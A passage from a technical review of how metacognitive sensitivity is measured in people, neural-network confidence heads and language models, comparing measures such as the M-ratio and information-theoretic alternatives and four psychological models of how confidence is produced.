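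Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner reported in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2023) that the M-ratio depends on the generative model, the process that produced the confidence. This is a problem here because the test was supposed to reveal that process. A difference in M-ratio between two networks might reflect a difference in how informative their confidence is, or a difference in accuracy or use of the confidence scale that the M-ratio fails to correct for with their kind of monitor.

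Even among readouts, M-ratio cannot distinguish a monitor whose evidence is noisy from one whose boundaries between ratings shift from trial to trial. As Fleming and Lau point out, both have a low M-ratio.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large datasets from people making two-choice judgements. To test validity, he degraded the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point on a few right answers and raising them by one point on a few wrong ones. This should lower a valid measure, and it lowered all 17. In one dataset, where 70 people completed 3,000 trials each, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

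Precision depends on how large such a fall is compared with the measure's ordinary fluctuations. With 50 trials, altering 2% of them lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice. With 400 trials, the fall was 1.04 standard deviations. Most of the measures were about equally precise. In this test, "valid" means only that a measure responds when confidence becomes less informative, and a measure can do so perfectly regardless of where the information came from.

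The preprint of the study, Rahnev's *Measuring metacognition*, gives detailed results on three nuisance variables, the first of which is task difficulty. Across four datasets, the type-2 area rose by an average of 2.24 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest, and meta-d′ rose by 2.41. The M-ratio barely changed, falling by 0.08, though the fall was statistically significant in one dataset. The difference meta-d′ − d′ fell by 0.61, as one would expect if monitors lose a roughly constant share of the evidence.

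The second variable is the general level of confidence. Rahnev merged either the two lowest ratings or the two highest, so that the same data seemed to come from a less confident or a more confident person. The M-ratio was 0.39 standard deviations higher in the more confident version. The third variable is bias towards one of the two answers. It had no detectable effect on any measure, but only one dataset, with ten people, was suitable.

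So the M-ratio largely works as intended for people on simple perceptual tasks. This suggests that the problem Rausch and colleagues describe is not large, but only for confidence produced the way people produce it. A confidence head may work differently, and the re-estimator's range from 1.40 to 1.95 shows how large the effect can be for another type of monitor.

### Language models on two-choice tasks

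Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to three 2025 language models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each task had two possible answers, as meta-d′ requires. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task, where d′ was above 3, used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

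M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, and all were reliably below 1. The study also shows that raw areas can mislead. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but the area did, rising and falling with d′. Over all nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between area and d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences, but a smaller area, in line with its lower d′.

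Servajean and Servajean describe the M-ratio as the fraction of the available information that the model used for its confidence. Their data would look the same if the models judged each sentence afresh when rating their confidence. The design allows this because the model gave its answer and its rating in response to the same prompt, with the sentence still available. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves, and say that only the reliability of the ratings matters for managing risk.

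The scale used to report confidence also affects the result. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six language models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and varied the scale on which they stated their confidence. On the usual 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

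A scale from 0 to 20 gave higher M-ratios for all six models, and for a seventh added as a check. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and the smaller Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.68. Restricting the scale to 60 to 100 gave much lower M-ratios, with GPT-5.2 falling to 0.69. Accuracy stayed stable between the coarser and finer scales, so the change came from the confidence ratings.

These numbers are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's, even though both papers use the name M-ratio. Dai and Wang define meta-d′ as the difference between the converted hit and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, which is the older type-2 d′. They also calculate d′ from the confidence in right and wrong answers, so it is not a separate measure of the task. They counted a rating as high if it was above 90% of the scale's range (or, in a second version, 95%). At the 90% threshold, a high rating is 91 or more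 on the 0 to 100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0 to 20 scale, and only 5 on the 0 to 5 scale. Type-2 d′ shifts with the threshold even for a perfect readout, so these different cutoffs may account for some of the difference between scales. Still, a language model's measured sensitivity depends partly on the scale it has to use, and a low score may mean that the model has good information but reports it poorly.

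### Open-ended questions

Meta-d′ requires two classes of input and a choice between them. In that setting, the errors on one class come from the lower tail of the same bell curve as the right answers, so d′ determines how confident an ideal readout should be when it is wrong. A question such as "Which city does this singer come from?" has one right answer and thousands of wrong ones. It has no second class of input, no criterion between two responses and no d′ in the usual sense, so the confidence an ideal readout should have in its errors is undetermined.

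A common workaround treats "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. Servajean and Servajean mention this option but warn that the model's assumptions may then fail. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, raises a stronger objection. Under this substitution, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio must be close to 1 whatever the monitor. In his data, the remaining variation in the ratio followed the relative spread of confidence among right and wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95. He used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper but dropped it.

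Its replacement comes from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, and *mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Cacioli's measure is

mutual information between correctness and confidence / entropy of correctness

This measure is 0 when confidence carries no information about errors and 1 when it predicts them perfectly. It does not assume normal distributions and works for any number of possible answers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) tested measures from the same family on people's confidence in matching faces.

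The new measure has the same limitation as the M-ratio. When the readout has two confidence ratings, divided at a distance of 1 from the criterion, its confidence removes 13% of the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. When the re-estimator has two ratings, based on whether its sample agrees with the answer, its confidence removes 33%.

Cacioli tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, 224,000 trials in all. For confidence, he took the average log-probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer. At the standard setting, on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the results were:

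| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | Type-2 area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The most informative confidence carried about twice as much information as the least informative. This affected how much the models improved when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. The base version of Llama improved by 26 points and Gemma by 17.

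Earlier versions of the paper had reported that confidence was less informative in more accurate models, largely because the automatic scorer rejected many right answers that were inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because some models write longer sentences than others. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was came to −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on the second set of questions. With only four models, neither figure means much. The correction was also incomplete. In a later sample of answers that the scorer still rejected, 18% were right. Marking errors can distort every measure in this section, because each one assumes the answers were marked correctly.

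This study takes each model's confidence from its word probabilities. The same computation produces these probabilities and the answer, so all four models have something close to a readout. Yet their scores differ by a factor of two. Gemma's confidence is less useful than Llama's for predicting errors, even though it is no less connected to the model's processing.

### Training a model to score higher

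Training can also change sensitivity. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked it to say yes or no to whether it knew each answer. To train the model, they made many slightly altered copies and scored each one on both replies. A right answer with a "yes" earned two points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned none, and the other two combinations earned one. They then made the next version of the model more like the copies that scored best.

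Type-2 d′ rose in every model. In Qwen2.5 3B it rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had no such training. But the model's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, and type-2 d′ does not correct for accuracy. Qwen2.5 1.5B is better evidence, because its type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one point. Park and colleagues also computed type-2 ROC areas for the Qwen models from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These rose too, so a shift in the threshold does not explain the gain.

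Park and colleagues wanted to show that the models draw on their own knowledge instead of judging whether a question looks easy. They taught a model invented facts before the training and found that it also became better at identifying which of those facts it had learned. This counts against an explanation based only on familiar types of question, but it does not connect the "yes" to the processing behind the answer. The model gives the two replies in separate conversations, so when it produces the "yes" it has no access to the states that produced the answer and can only process the question again. As with ConfidNet, the training rewarded the use of any information that improved the prediction, whatever its source.

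## Four models of how confidence is produced

An M-ratio doesn't show how the monitor arrived at its confidence. Rausch and Hellmann (2023) argue that a good measure of metacognition needs an explicit model of that process that fits the data. Psychologists have developed four main types of model. Each can be read as a hypothesis about which quantities determine a confidence head's output.

### Four routes from evidence to confidence

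In every model, the class d produces a decision variable x, and the sign of x determines the answer a. The models differ in how they then generate confidence.

| Model | Route to the answer | Route to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | class → x → answer | x → confidence |
| Post-decisional | class → x → answer | x and later evidence → confidence |
| Hierarchical | class → x → answer | x → noisy copy of x; copy and answer → confidence |
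| Second-order | class → x → answer | class → separate sample y, correlated with x; y and answer → confidence |

The *first-order model* is the readout used in the running example. If the noise in x has standard deviation σx, the log-odds that the answer is right are 2|x|/σx².

In the *post-decisional model*, evidence keeps arriving after the answer. A person presses a button and then goes on thinking about what they saw. Fleming and Daw represent the late evidence as a second sample n, drawn from N(d, σx²) like the first, which the monitor adds to x:

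log-odds that the answer is right = 2a(x + n)/σx²

This monitor combines the readout with the re-estimator, using both the original decision variable and a new sample of the input. On the earlier trial, where x was 0.3 and the answer was right, a late sample of 0.5 gives a confidence of 83%. Raising x to 1.3 increases confidence to 97%. The monitor therefore tracks x, although part of its confidence comes from evidence the decision didn't use.

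The *hierarchical model* is the noisy readout. The versions that psychologists fit to people are usually cruder than the one in the running example. They divide the range of the degraded copy into ratings, and they assign the lowest rating if noise moves the copy across the criterion, so that it favours the answer the person did not give.

In the *second-order model*, the monitor uses its own sample to infer what evidence the decision system probably had when it answered.

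### How the second-order monitor infers the decider's state

Fleming and Daw introduce the model with two people. An Actor looks at a stimulus and chooses left or right. A Confidence-rater looks at the same stimulus, sees the Actor's choice and judges whether it was correct. They propose that one person can judge their own choices in the same way. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the model gives a monitor no special insight into the system it belongs to.

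The two samples follow a bivariate normal distribution. Within a class, x and y both have mean d, and their variances and covariance are

var(x) = σx², var(y) = σy², cov(x, y) = ρσxσy

The model has three parameters: the noise in the decision variable (σx), the noise in the monitor's sample (σy), and the correlation between the two (ρ). The monitor has access to all three, but on a given trial it receives only y and the answer a.

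By Bayes' rule, with equally common classes, the probability of class d given y and a is proportional to

P(y | d) × P(a | y, d)

The first factor is the evidence about the class from the monitor's own sample. As in the readout, it adds 2ay/σy² to the log-odds that the answer is right.

For the second factor, the monitor has to estimate x. Suppose the class is d. Then y − d is the noise in the monitor's sample, and if ρ is above 0, some of that noise is probably in x too. Given y and d, x is normally distributed with

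mean = d + k(y − d), where k = ρσx/σy

standard deviation = s = σx√(1 − ρ²)

The monitor doesn't need the exact value of x. It needs the probability that x fell on the side of the criterion that produces the answer a, which is

P(a | y, d) = Φ(a[d + k(y − d)]/s)

It calculates this probability twice, once on the assumption that the answer is right (d = a) and once on the assumption that it is wrong (d = −a). The logarithm of the ratio is what the answer adds:

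log-odds that the answer is right = 2ay/σy² + ln[ Φ((1 + k(ay − 1))/s) / Φ((−1 + k(ay + 1))/s) ]

For example, suppose both noise levels are 1, ρ is 0.6, the answer is +1 and the monitor's sample is −0.5. The sample favors class −1 and contributes −1 to the log-odds that the answer is right. Given this sample, the expected value of x is 0.1 if the class is +1, so the answer +1 has a 55% chance. If the class is −1, the expected value is −0.7 and the chance is 19%. The answer +1 is therefore 2.9 times as likely when the class is +1, which contributes 1.06 to the log-odds. The two contributions nearly cancel, and confidence is 51%. If ρ were 0, the answer would count as independent evidence, as it does for the re-estimator, and confidence would be 66%.

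### Where the other models and monitors fit

The other three models are special cases. If ρ is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, y is identical to x, so the answer adds no information and the formula reduces to the first-order model.

The post-decisional model fits the same scheme if we halve the sum x + n so that its mean is d again. With σx = 1, the halved sum has a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with x. This makes k equal to 1, so the expected value of x is y whichever class is true. The answer is therefore equally likely in both cases, and the logarithm is zero. In general, a monitor that optimally combines x with later evidence satisfies σy = ρσx.

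The hierarchical model reverses the roles, making y a noisy copy of x. The copy has more noise than the original, with σx = ρσy, and here the answer does add information.

| Monitor (σx = 1) | σy | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1 | 1 |
| Post-decisional, with an equally good late sample | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Noisy readout | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Re-estimator | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | infinite | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same correlation with the decision variable, but their type-2 areas are about 0.95 and 0.67, so the correlation alone is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects errors.

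Fleming and Daw use the scheme to explain why some experiments seem to favour a serial design, in which confidence comes after the decision stage, while others seem to favour a parallel one. The same second-order system looks serial when ρ is high and the monitor's sample is the noisier of the two, and parallel when ρ is low.

### Why sharing evidence hides errors

Suppose the monitor's noise stays fixed and only ρ changes. With both noise levels at 1, the classifier is right on 84.1% of trials throughout, and the results are:

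| ρ | Type-2 area | Share of errors given confidence below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0% |

The monitor's sample is equally accurate in every row, but the monitor detects fewer errors as ρ rises. An error happens when noise pushes x to the wrong side of the criterion. For example, an input of class +1 has x = −0.5 when the noise is −1.5. If ρ is 0, the monitor's sample is on average 1, which contradicts the wrong answer. At ρ = 0.6 the average is only 0.1, and at ρ = 1 the sample is −0.5, which supports the wrong answer. Fleming and Daw found the same decline in their simulations, and suggest that some people who lose insight into their own behaviour may have a monitor too closely coupled to their decisions.

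This is a problem for trying to find self-monitoring by looking for the head that catches the most errors, because with the noise fixed, that head is the one that shares least with the system it monitors. It may also partly explain why ConfidNet became slightly better at picking out errors when Corbière and colleagues gave it its own copy of the feature layers, since separate layers could have lowered the correlation. But the tuning could equally have reduced the noise in the head's evidence, and their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

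The condition that the noise stays fixed matters because a cleaner connection from x to a noisy readout both raises ρ and lowers σy. The type-2 area then rises from 0.67 towards 0.80 because the readout has better evidence.

Even with fixed noise, the area can stop falling before ρ reaches 1. If σy is 1.41, it falls from 0.84 at ρ = 0 to 0.67 at ρ = 0.71, where the monitor is the noisy readout, then rises to 0.77 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the two samples contain the same noise at different strengths, and a monitor given the ratio of those strengths can calculate the value of x under each class. Sometimes only one of the two values is consistent with the answer, so the monitor can determine with certainty whether the answer is correct. A trained head would need a very precise estimate of its own noise to do this.

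A model of memory, the *stochastic detection and retrieval model* (SDRM), makes the opposite prediction. One sample of a memory determines whether the person retrieves it, a second determines their confidence, and a higher correlation between the two makes confidence more accurate. Fleming and Daw attribute the difference to how confidence is computed, since SDRM compares the second sample with thresholds and makes no inference about the first. The task also affects the prediction. If the class were always +1 and the monitor knew it, answers would be right exactly when x was above 0, and a monitor that shared the noise in x would predict success better. Retrieving a memory is closer to that case, because a stronger trace makes success more likely, whereas strong evidence in a two-choice task can point to the wrong class. It is an empirical question which case is the better guide to a language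 model that answers open questions.

### Which model fits people best

Psychologists can't observe people's decision variables directly, so they test these models by fitting them to answers and ratings. In 2016, Maniscalco and Lau used a masking experiment, in which a second shape appears just after the target and makes it harder to see. People identified the target and rated how visible it was. Maniscalco and Lau compared models with a single stream of evidence, hierarchical models, and *dual-channel* models, in which a "conscious" channel handles high ratings and an "unconscious" one contributes to low ratings. The best model was a hierarchical one in which the signal decays and picks up noise on its way to the rating.

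This counts against dual channels more than against separate monitors in general, because the conscious channel in the best dual-channel version supplies both the high ratings and the answers that go with them, unlike a re-estimator, which doesn't supply answers.

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, ran a much wider comparison, with 14 models and three large data sets:

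| Task | People | Trials each | Levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more Xs or Os in a grid? | 59 | 3,500 | 1 |
| Does a striped patch tilt left or right? | 20 | 2,800 | 3 |
| Are the dots drifting left or right? | 45 | 1,600 | 8 |

For each person and model, the researchers searched for the parameters that made the recorded answers and ratings most probable. They then compared the fits, with a penalty for extra parameters.

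A model they had proposed in 2021 fitted best on the first two tasks. It resembles the noisy readout, but the noise is in the thresholds between ratings. This noise is *lognormal*, meaning the logarithm of each threshold's distance from the criterion is normally distributed, so thresholds further from the criterion vary more from trial to trial. On the third task, a *positive evidence* model fitted best. It assumes separate evidence for each answer and bases confidence only on the evidence for the chosen one.

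Shekhar and Rahnev then built a hybrid that beat the earlier winners on all three data sets. It combines the lognormal noise with a cue from another model, the stimulus's *visibility*. That model defines visibility as the strength of the stimulus on the trial compared with the average over the experiment, so it depends on the input and not on x. Taken at face value, the best account of human confidence is a noisy readout combined with a judgement of how easy the stimulus was to see. That judgement is much like the difficulty score from the drone's failure-predicting network. However, Shekhar and Rahnev designed the hybrid after seeing which models did well on these data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

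The second-order model was among the 14, and Shekhar and Rahnev believe that nobody had fitted it to real data before, despite its popularity.

Another entrant came from Boundy-Singer and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that confidence is a noisy estimate of how reliable the decision is. The monitor takes the distance of x from the criterion and divides it by its own estimate of the noise:

confidence variable = |x − criterion| / σ̂

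The estimate σ̂ varies from trial to trial around the true σx, again with a lognormal distribution. The spread of σ̂, called *meta-uncertainty*, describes the monitor's uncertainty about its own noise. At x = 1, estimates of 0.8 and 1.25 give confidence values of 1.25 and 0.8. At x = 0.1 they give 0.125 and 0.08, so a poor estimate hardly changes confidence for a near tie. In both experiments that varied difficulty, some other model fitted better than this one.

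Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, tested the post-decisional model more directly by controlling when the evidence arrived. Twenty people watched sequences of tilted patches and judged which of two overlapping distributions the tilts came from. At first they answered whenever they felt ready. Later they saw the same sequences again, sometimes with at least four more patches than they had ever needed, and had to wait for a cue before answering.

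The extra patches barely improved people's answers. A model in which people silently commit to a decision and ignore later patches fitted the answers better than one without a stopping point. But adding a separate stopping point for confidence made the model of confidence fit worse, and on the long sequences, all the evidence up to the last patch predicted confidence better than the evidence up to four patches earlier. In the best model, the answer and the confidence start from the same noisy evidence. The model is part hierarchical, because confidence has additional noise, and part post-decisional, because evidence for confidence continues to accumulate after the decision.

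### How far ratings can identify the model

Such comparisons rule out some models, but the winning model varies. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (2022), Locke and colleagues compared models based on probabilities, on the strength of the evidence and on simple cues in the stimulus. A model based on simple cues won overall. But each of the four kinds of model they tested had support from at least one person's data, according to *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition*, which contrasts their result with Shekhar and Rahnev's. That paper suggests choosing experimental conditions in advance to distinguish the candidate models.

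Some models cannot be distinguished under the usual conditions. For example, the lognormal-threshold model and the noisy-reliability model predict the same ratings at a single level of difficulty, although the first puts the noise in the thresholds and the second puts it in the monitor's reliability estimate, σ̂. In the second model, a rating is high when |x|/σ̂ is above some threshold t, which is the same as |x| being above t × σ̂. Since σ̂ is lognormal, t × σ̂ is a threshold with lognormal noise. Shekhar and Rahnev note that adding normally distributed noise to the signal or to the thresholds also gives equivalent models.

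The same problem arises in testing whether confidence is a probability. If difficulty never changes, ratings based on the probability of being right put all answers in the same order as ratings based on the raw distance of x from the criterion. The two orders can differ when the noise varies, because the same x then implies different probabilities. Xue (2024) looked for this difference in three experiments and fitted 16 models. The results strongly favoured thresholds on the evidence itself. People may therefore use something like a readout, but without its formula for turning x into a probability.

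Shekhar and Rahnev also tested their method by simulating data from each model, fitting all the models to those data, and checking whether the comparison identified the model that had generated them. It usually did, except for SDRM, but much less reliably when there was only one level of difficulty. They also checked whether the fits recovered the parameters used in the simulation. For the second-order model, the fits recovered at least one parameter poorly.

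That is a serious limitation here, because the second-order model's parameters are what distinguish a readout from a re-estimator. In the running example, a change in one parameter can offset a change in the other. The type-2 area is 0.84 with σy = 1 and ρ = 0.6, and also with σy = 1.41 and ρ = 0, where the monitor shares no noise with the decision.

These models may not carry over fully to networks. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* that traditional models of confidence mostly cover choices between two simple stimuli. A classifier with a hundred classes has no single x. However, researchers can inspect a network's internal values, so they can often record the decision variable and the monitor's evidence and calculate ρ without fitting ratings.

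Even an exact value of ρ would not settle whether the monitor tracks x. Consider two monitors. The first belongs to a separate network that receives the same grainy image as the classifier. Grain with a variance of 0.6 affects both networks, and each adds private noise with a variance of 0.4. The second monitor receives x and mixes it with a poor sample n of its own, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2:

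y = 0.6x + 0.4n

For both monitors, y has mean d, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with x. The two monitors therefore produce the same pattern of answers and confidence over any number of trials, and recordings of x and y would not distinguish them. But if someone intervenes in the classifier to raise x by 1, the second monitor's y rises by 0.6 and the first monitor's y does not change. Fleming and Daw deliberately leave open where the correlation comes from. Grain in the image can produce it without any connection between the two networks, and only a test that holds the image fixed can rule out that source.

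## Behavioural signatures that separate the models

Fitting models to confidence ratings often fails to rule out all but one. Psychologists therefore also look for *signatures*, patterns in the answers and the confidence that some models predict and others rule out. None of the five signatures below can show that a monitor receives the decision variable, but some can show that it uses something else.

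### Rising confidence on right answers, falling confidence on errors

Researchers look for the *X-pattern* by varying the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, and plotting average confidence against it, with separate lines for right answers and errors. In this pattern, confidence rises with stimulus strength for right answers and falls for errors, so the plot looks like half of an X.

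It is tempting to read the falling line as insight, as if the monitor noticed that it should have got an easy item right. But a readout produces the same line without recognising any errors. Suppose the inputs in the running example come in three strengths, so that x has a mean of ±0.5, ±1 or ±2, and the monitors keep their formulas. The readout's confidence depends on the distance of x from the criterion, and the re-estimator's on ay, the agreement between its own sample and the answer. Their averages are:

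| Strength | Distance of x, right answers | Distance of x, errors | ay, right answers | ay, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 | 2 | −2 |

Errors on strong inputs are mostly near ties, so the readout gives them low confidence. The re-estimator also gives them low confidence, because its own sample contradicts the answer. Fleming and Daw found the X-pattern in simulations of the first-order, post-decisional and second-order models. Shekhar and colleagues had 60 people identify digits from eight alternatives. They found the pattern in people's confidence and in one network's confidence, for all seven ways of computing it that they tried.

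The pattern rules out monitors that receive neither the answer nor anything from the decision. The constant monitor gives two flat lines, and a pure difficulty score like the drone's gives right and wrong answers the same confidence at each strength.

Some researchers include in the signature a prediction that confidence should average 75% on inputs that favour neither class. This follows if strengths vary evenly over a wide range, because the probability that the answer is right is then Φ(|x|), which on a neutral input is equally likely to take any value between 50% and 100%. The readout in the running example is based on a single strength and would average 78% on neutral inputs. Simulations in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) showed that the average is no longer 75% when strength comes in a few discrete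 steps, as it does in most experiments.

Adler and Ma showed in 2018, as Rausch and Zehetleitner recount, that confidence in errors need not fall with stimulus strength if the stimulus indicates the right answer only probabilistically. For example, a patch that clearly tilts right may occasionally belong to the "left" class, and an ideal observer will then be confidently wrong.

Rausch and Zehetleitner also consider an observer who can perceive how strong the stimulus is. A driver in heavy rain, for example, is unsure about a traffic light partly because they can see the rain. Confidence can then rise with strength on errors as well as on right answers, a pattern they call the *double increase*. If the readout has access to the strength s, its log-odds are 2s|x|. On errors, these average 0.64, 1.05 and 1.49 at the three strengths, because s grows faster than |x| shrinks. A re-estimator that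 has access to the strength but has a poor sample, with a noise standard deviation of 2, also shows a rise on errors, from 0.68 to 1.17 to 1.76, so the double increase does not separate the two monitors either.

*Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* reports that both patterns occur in people's data. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) used 60 questions and measured ease by the share of correct answers. People's confidence in errors rose again on the easiest questions, and the older language model GPT-4 separated right answers from errors less clearly than people did. Such departures from the X-pattern reveal little about where the confidence came from, because an ideal observer can also depart from it.

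### Confidence below one half

In a two-choice task, confidence below 50% means the monitor assigns the other answer a higher probability. People reach this state when they press the wrong key and notice at once.

A readout's confidence in the classifier's answer can't fall below 50%, as Fleming and Daw point out, because if x had favoured the other class, the classifier would have given the other answer. The same holds for a noisy readout that weighs its evidence correctly. Every value x could have had favours the answer given, so the average over those values does too. A cruder noisy readout bases its confidence only on its degraded copy of x, so its confidence falls below 50% whenever noise moves the copy across the criterion.

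| Monitor | Tracks x? | Errors below 50% | Right answers below 50% | Share of answers below 50% that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | yes | 0% | 0% | none below 50% |
| Noisy readout | yes | 0% | 0% | none below 50% |
| Crude noisy readout | yes | 32% | 16% | 28% |
| Post-decisional, with an equally good late sample | yes | 67% | 3% | 80% |
| Re-estimator | no | 57% | 3% | 76% |

Reversing every answer in which the re-estimator has less than 50% confidence would raise the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 90%. A monitor that uses only x could not produce this gain, because the classifier already makes the best use of x.

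The last column makes the test stricter. The experimenter should also check that most answers with confidence below 50% are wrong, since noise or bad calibration can also produce such low values. If most are wrong, the monitor has information that the decision did not use.

This reasoning assumes that the criterion is in the best place. If it moves to 0.5, an input with x = 0.3 gets the answer −1, although x slightly favours +1. A readout that uses the true midpoint would then give that answer a confidence of 35%. The test also needs exactly two choices. With ten classes, a classifier can pick the most probable class even when that class has a probability of only 30%. The equivalent sign in that case is a monitor that gives another class a higher probability than the chosen one.

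People partly choose how low their confidence must fall before they report an error. Fleming and Daw note that incentives can move this threshold above or below 50%, so numerical confidence ratings are more useful here than a button marked "mistake".

### An M-ratio above 1

The re-estimator's M-ratio of 1.65 comes from evidence beyond the decision variable. Fleming and Daw interpret values above 1 in people the same way and report seeing them routinely in experiments. They simulated a second-order monitor with a correlation of 0.5 and found that meta-d′ regularly exceeded d′ when the monitor's sample was much less noisy than the decision's. Maniscalco and Lau instead suggested that values above 1 come from estimation error or from a criterion that shifts between trials.

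If the true ratio is 1, many estimates will land above it through estimation error alone. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, estimated a ratio of 1.06 for a group of 23 people with about 60 trials each, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.32. Because that range includes 1, the result is not evidence of anything beyond a readout.

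A shifting criterion can have a large effect. Suppose the classifier's criterion varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Some answers then go against x, and the measured d′ falls from 2 to 1.79. A monitor that receives x and the answer, but not the shifts, assigns confidence below 50% to 33% of errors and 4% of right answers. If it gives two ratings, split at 50%, its M-ratio is about 1.5. It reaches this ratio because it uses x without the noise that the shifting criterion added to the decision, not because it has a second sample of the input.

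On both readings, the monitor's evidence is in some way better than what determined the answer, unless the result is a statistical accident. The readings differ on whether the monitor has any more information about the input. This distinction matters for language models that choose their words with some randomness. Such a model can pick the less likely of two answers while its probabilities still favour the other, and a monitor that has access to those probabilities could then detect the error without re-examining the question.

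A high M-ratio and confidence below 50% tend to occur together. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the monitors with ratios above 1 were also the ones that detected errors. However, confidence below 50% can reveal extra evidence that the ratio misses. The re-estimator whose sample has a noise of 1.68 has an M-ratio of exactly 1, like the readout, but its confidence falls below 50% on 21% of errors and only 2% of right answers.

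Both results are evidence against a pure readout, so neither can also be evidence that a monitor reads the decision variable. If a confidence head overrules the classifier and is usually right to do so, the head uses something the decision did not. It may also use x. The post-decisional monitor, for example, tracks x and detects more errors than the re-estimator does.

### The effect of having answered

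A monitor that lacks full access to x can gain information from the answer, which shows which side of the criterion x fell on. In the running example, receiving the answer raises the re-estimator's type-2 area from 0.5 to 0.92. The area is 0.5 without the answer because every input is equally hard, so the re-estimator's own sample can't predict whether the classifier will be right. The readout's area is 0.80 with or without the answer, because x already determines the answer.

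Fleming and Daw draw two predictions from the second-order model. Confidence ratings given after answering should separate right answers from errors better than ratings given before, and they should be lower on average. The first-order model predicts no difference, and the post-decisional model predicts one only if more evidence arrives in the meantime.

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) ran such an experiment in *But I Was So Sure!*. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, briefly saw a possible solution and judged whether it was correct. The wrong solutions differed from the right ones by one or two letters. One group rated its confidence after making the judgement, and another rated it after seeing the solution but before making the judgement. The log-odds of a correct judgement rose by 0.63 with each step up the four-point confidence scale in the first group and by 0.40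 in the second. Fleming and Daw, who learned of the study after running their simulations, count it as support.

The support is weak. The comparison included 58 people in two separate groups, and its one-sided p-value of 0.046 would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test. High ratings were equally common in the two groups, so the predicted fall in confidence did not appear.

*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans, 2020) compared confidence ratings given before and after an answer within the same people, who judged whether most dots in a display were red or green. In the first experiment, with 15 people, the difference between meta-d′ and d′ was larger when people rated their confidence after answering than when they rated it before learning which key meant which colour. It was not significantly larger than when they rated their confidence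 after learning the keys but before pressing one. In the second experiment, with 19 people, this latter comparison was significant, and confidence was also slightly lower after the answer, as the model predicts. Pooling the two experiments gave stronger evidence than either alone.

Extra time is a rival explanation, because a rating given later can draw on more processing. Wokke and colleagues inserted a one-second pause before every response and found that d′ was no higher when the rating came last. But that check only tests the evidence used for the decision. Confidence could still improve with time, because people can keep gathering evidence for it after settling on an answer, as Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian found in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation* (2020).

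Filevich and colleagues had people watch red and green patterns alternate for five seconds and decide which colour had been on screen longer. On half the trials, people reported their decision before rating their confidence. On the other half, they only rated their confidence. On some trials they also held down keys to track the colour as it changed. Tracking made them more confident without changing their M-ratio. Reporting the decision had no clear effect on average confidence or the M-ratio.

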